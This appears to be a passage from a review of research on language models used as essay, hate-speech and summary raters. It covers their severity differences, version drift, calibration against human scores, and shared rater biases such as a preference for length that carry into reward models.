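In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models from four providers score 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays. Sunkavalli wrote down the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to report only the striking results.

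On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient model scored 30 points above the human scores on average, and the most severe scored 189 points below. Yet all 12 models correlated with the human scores about equally well, between .47 and .56. A developer who chose a judge by its correlation would not see that a similarly correlated judge could score 219 points higher or lower on average. On the English essays, the gap between the highest and lowest model averages was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by 1% or less. Comparing the range of 11 models with the gap between two people exaggerates the contrast, but even by a fairer measure, the models' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters'.

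Most of the models were stricter than human raters. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) also found that models tended to give lower scores than people did, and attributed this mainly to a stricter standard rather than to giving too much weight to essay length.

A model's severity can also change when its provider updates it. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and severity changed in all five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while a newer version of Amazon's Nova Lite scored them 125 points higher than the old one. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen scores fall sharply even if its students wrote as well as before.

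Some of Sunkavalli's other predictions failed. Correcting for severity did not clearly change which judges agreed best with people, though the test could have detected only large changes. An early analysis suggested that the models showed more halo than trained raters, but a better-matched comparison found no good evidence of this. Scoring each quality in a separate request roughly halved the halo in the models tested.

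Having the same model score an essay several times made the result more stable but not more accurate, so Sunkavalli tried correcting the models with 100 essays that humans had already scored. The next table shows the average error for all 12 models. It also shows what would happen to students at a pass mark of 600 if the old Nova Lite, one of the most severe models, did the scoring. The percentages are shares of all essays.

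| Correction | Typical error (points) | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Add the average difference | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Also stretch or shrink the scale | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Match the whole distribution of scores | 178 | 14% | 14% |

Adding the average difference prevented most of the wrongful fails, and ten human-scored essays were enough to reduce the typical error to 167 points. But the corrected model still put 26% of essays on the wrong side of the pass mark. The remaining errors came from disagreements about particular essays, which no general correction for severity can fix. The most elaborate method did worse than the simple ones, probably because it needs more than 100 essays.

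On two of the four sets of English essays, the models also scored weak essays too high and strong ones too low. On another set, the pattern was reversed. Adding the same number of points to every score can't correct either pattern, and because the pattern varies between sets, a correction from one exam may not work on the next.

The human scores for the Brazilian essays came from websites where students submit practice essays, and nobody knows how many people scored each essay. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be errors in the human scores. The models were also older than the best ones available in late 2026, so these effects may now be larger or smaller.

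*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compared nine models with people on a different task, judging hateful comments on social media. It used a Rasch scale based on the ratings of 11,143 people, who had answered ten questions about each comment, from whether it was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. All nine models reported signs of hatefulness more readily than the median person. Across a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to do so less readily ($r = .52$), so the gap may shrink as models improve.

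The models' ratings also depended on things that shouldn't matter. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, most models became less likely to rate comments as hateful, although the change was statistically significant only for the four least capable models. All nine were also more likely than expected to rate comments about Muslims as hateful, and most were less likely than expected to rate comments about gay people as hateful. Subtracting one severity value per model would not remove these differences.

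The models' high agreement with one another on the question about violence (.76, where 1 is perfect) hid another problem with how they used the answer options. It should take a more violent comment to get "strongly agree" than to get "agree", but their answers didn't consistently fit that pattern.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* examined the differences between raters that remain after a Rasch model adjusts for severity. Seventeen small open language models and eight people scored 1,600 news summaries on four qualities. The language models' quality estimates correlated only .37 with the people's. With only the three expert raters and the seven largest language models included, agreement on the order of the summaries was much higher, at .69.

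The study then measured how far the actual scores were from those the Rasch model predicted, which shows where raters still disagree or behave unexpectedly. The correlation between people's and models' gaps was only .15, so the two groups mostly had trouble with different cases. It was no higher for the experts and larger models. Models had more trouble judging whether a summary was faithful to its article, and people had more trouble judging whether it was coherent.

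The study fitted people and models separately, as Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish did with their 19 sources. This matters less here, because adding a constant to one group's estimates doesn't change a correlation, and the main results held under several other ways of calibrating the scores. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the study is a poor guide to the strongest judges. A company that uses both people and models still has reason to compare them on each quality separately before deciding which should judge it.

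### Errors that every rater shares

Even with perfect links and plenty of data, a statistical model can't find an error that all the raters make. Suppose annotators choose between answers A and B, and each annotator $r$ has a liking for length, $b_r$. If $L$ is an answer's length in hundreds of words, the log odds of choosing A are

$$Q_A - Q_B + b_r(L_A - L_B)$$

Three annotators have $b_r$ values of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, although extra length is worth nothing in itself. The analyst can tell from their disagreements that these values are spaced 0.5 apart. But subtracting 1 from every $b_r$ and adding $L$ to each answer's quality would leave the predictions unchanged, so the analyst can't tell what the actual values are. This is the same problem as with the unlinked essays, except that having annotators share more work can't solve it.

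Analysts usually deal with this by assuming that the average rater is unbiased. The three annotators then seem to have values of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and their shared preference for length becomes part of the answers' estimated quality. If two answers are equally good but one is 200 words longer, the longer one gets an extra 2 logits, so the adjusted model predicts that an average annotator will choose it 88% of the time. A reward model trained on these adjusted estimates would still learn to score longer answers higher.

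The developer needs information from outside the ratings to find the shared error. It could add 200 useless words to some answers and see how often annotators choose the padded version. But someone first has to decide that the words are useless, and statistics can't make that decision. If the company's guidelines or experts favor padding, correcting annotators or model judges to match them will make the labels worse. Zhang and Esposito's support tickets provide a check that doesn't depend on the raters or the scoring form. A chatbot developer could similarly check whether fewer users have to repeat their question after answers with higher adjusted scores.
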